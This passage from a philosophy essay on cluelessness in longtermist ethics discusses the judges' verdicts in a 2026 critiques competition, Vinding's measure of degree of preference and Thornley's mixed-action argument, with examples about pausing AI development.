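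### Getting some guidance from unclear estimates

Metanormative bracketing leaves out the clueless view because that view gives no guidance. Other competition entries tried to get some guidance from it. Aldred (2026), in *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, reports that the organisers received 76 entries. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote *Bracketing Cluelessness*. They saw promise in the winning essays but had not significantly changed their minds, and they did not award the extra prize of up to $50,000 for an exceptional entry. All three had already published work defending or building on cluelessness, so the fact that they were largely unpersuaded is only weak evidence that the argument for cluelessness is sound.

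Magnus Vinding objects to the maximality rule that Mogensen and DiGiovanni use. If 999 sets of probabilities favour restraint and one doesn't, the rule treats the options as incomparable, just as it would if the sets were evenly split. The same objection applies to a constraint that can be overridden only when every reasonable set of probabilities puts the good above the threshold, since one eccentric set could block the asteroid mission.

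Vinding would let one option be preferable to another to some degree. One measure he gives as an example is the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges, divided by the sum of their half-widths. In the earlier example, restraint had a total between −899 and +901, and unrestrained development was fixed at zero. Restraint's range has a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 900, so restraint is preferable to a degree of about 0.001.

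That preference is very slight and fragile. If the clueless view's range ran from −1,000 to +990, the total would run from −899 to +892, with a midpoint of −3.5, and unrestrained development would instead be slightly preferable. One judge similarly objected that the boundaries of such ranges are too fuzzy to support even a judgement of degree.

Elliott Thornley's *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, listed in the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), argues that even a clueless consequentialist can sometimes rule an option out. Suppose nobody has any idea whether a pause would help or hurt. A full pause is worth +10 if pauses help and −10 if they hurt, while racing ahead is worth the reverse. A badly designed half-measure is worth −1 in either case. Tossing a coin to choose between pausing and racing has an expected value of 0 in either case,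 so it is better than the half-measure however likely pauses are to help.

This is a clever counterexample to the claim that no one is ever justified in preferring one act to another on impartial grounds. But it doesn't help anyone choose between pausing and racing, since each is best on some set of probabilities. The essay suggests choosing an option that we can identify as uniquely best on at least one such set.

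A judge replied that this is very weak support. Continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one set of probabilities but terrible on another, on which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause. The judge was reluctant to let such weak support override other plausible moral views. If the judge is right, an employee who thinks her company is wrongly endangering people shouldn't keep building its models merely because doing so would be best on one reasonable guess about the far future.
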